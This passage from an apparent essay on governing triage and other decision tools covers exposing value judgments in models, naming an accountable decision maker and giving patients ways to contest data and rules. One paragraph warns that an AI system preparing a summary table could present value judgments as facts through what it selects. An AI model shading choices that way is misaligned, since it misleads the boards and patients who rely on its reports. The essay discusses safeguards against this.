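| Save the most years | 36 | 640 | 28% |
| Toss a coin | 33 | 490 | 40% |

Board members don't need to understand the model to see that moving from the first rule to the second would lead to four more deaths, add 140 years of life and take away nearly half of older patients' beds. Without the last column, the board might not notice who would lose beds. An analyst who leaves out a similar column for poor or disabled patients has made a moral choice for the board, so its members should be able to ask for more columns.

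The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* describes an essay in which Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania discusses 65 value-laden decisions within policy analysis. A board that had to vote on all 65 would probably soon start accepting the defaults. A tool can help by varying each one and reporting which of them would change the recommendation. For example, when Goodwill weighed lives against years for her two patients, she only needed to know that the answer changed at sixteen years per life.

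An AI system that prepares such a table could also present value judgments as facts, because it selects what to include. The board could let the patients' representatives examine the same data with a different system, and keep the original figures available to anyone who wants to check them. This would take more effort than reading one summary, but people who see only that summary can't tell what it omits.

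Somebody then has to choose, and the public should know who. Decision analysts, who build such models for managers, already work this way. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a model as a way for "an accountable decision maker" to explore different assumptions, with the analyst in a supporting role. The person named as responsible should be somebody who could have decided otherwise, so if a minister sets the threshold, a clerk who applies it shouldn't have to defend it to a patient.

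The people who decide must also be free to refuse the tool altogether. They can easily lose this freedom, because by the time a board sees a model, its staff may have spent years and a lot of money on it. Green's proposal would help, since the agency would have to justify the tool before using it. The people it might harm should also be heard at that stage. A board can change its mind later only if the hospital keeps enough trained staff to make decisions without the tool.

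People also need a way to contest both the data a tool uses and the moral rule it applies. A patient may say that the tool has her blood pressure wrong, which a nurse can check in a minute. She may instead object to the hospital counting years of life at all, and a nurse can't change that rule. If the hospital sends both complaints to the same desk, it will correct the blood pressure and file the objection without acting on it. It would do better to collect objections to the rule and put them before the board on a fixed date, with figures on who got the beds and what happened to those who didn't.

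All this is worth doing when a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, when people can't avoid the tool, or when they disagree about what it is for. A triage tool meets all three conditions, and so does a threshold that determines which medicines a health service will buy. The same work would be excessive for a tool that decides which corridor to clean first.
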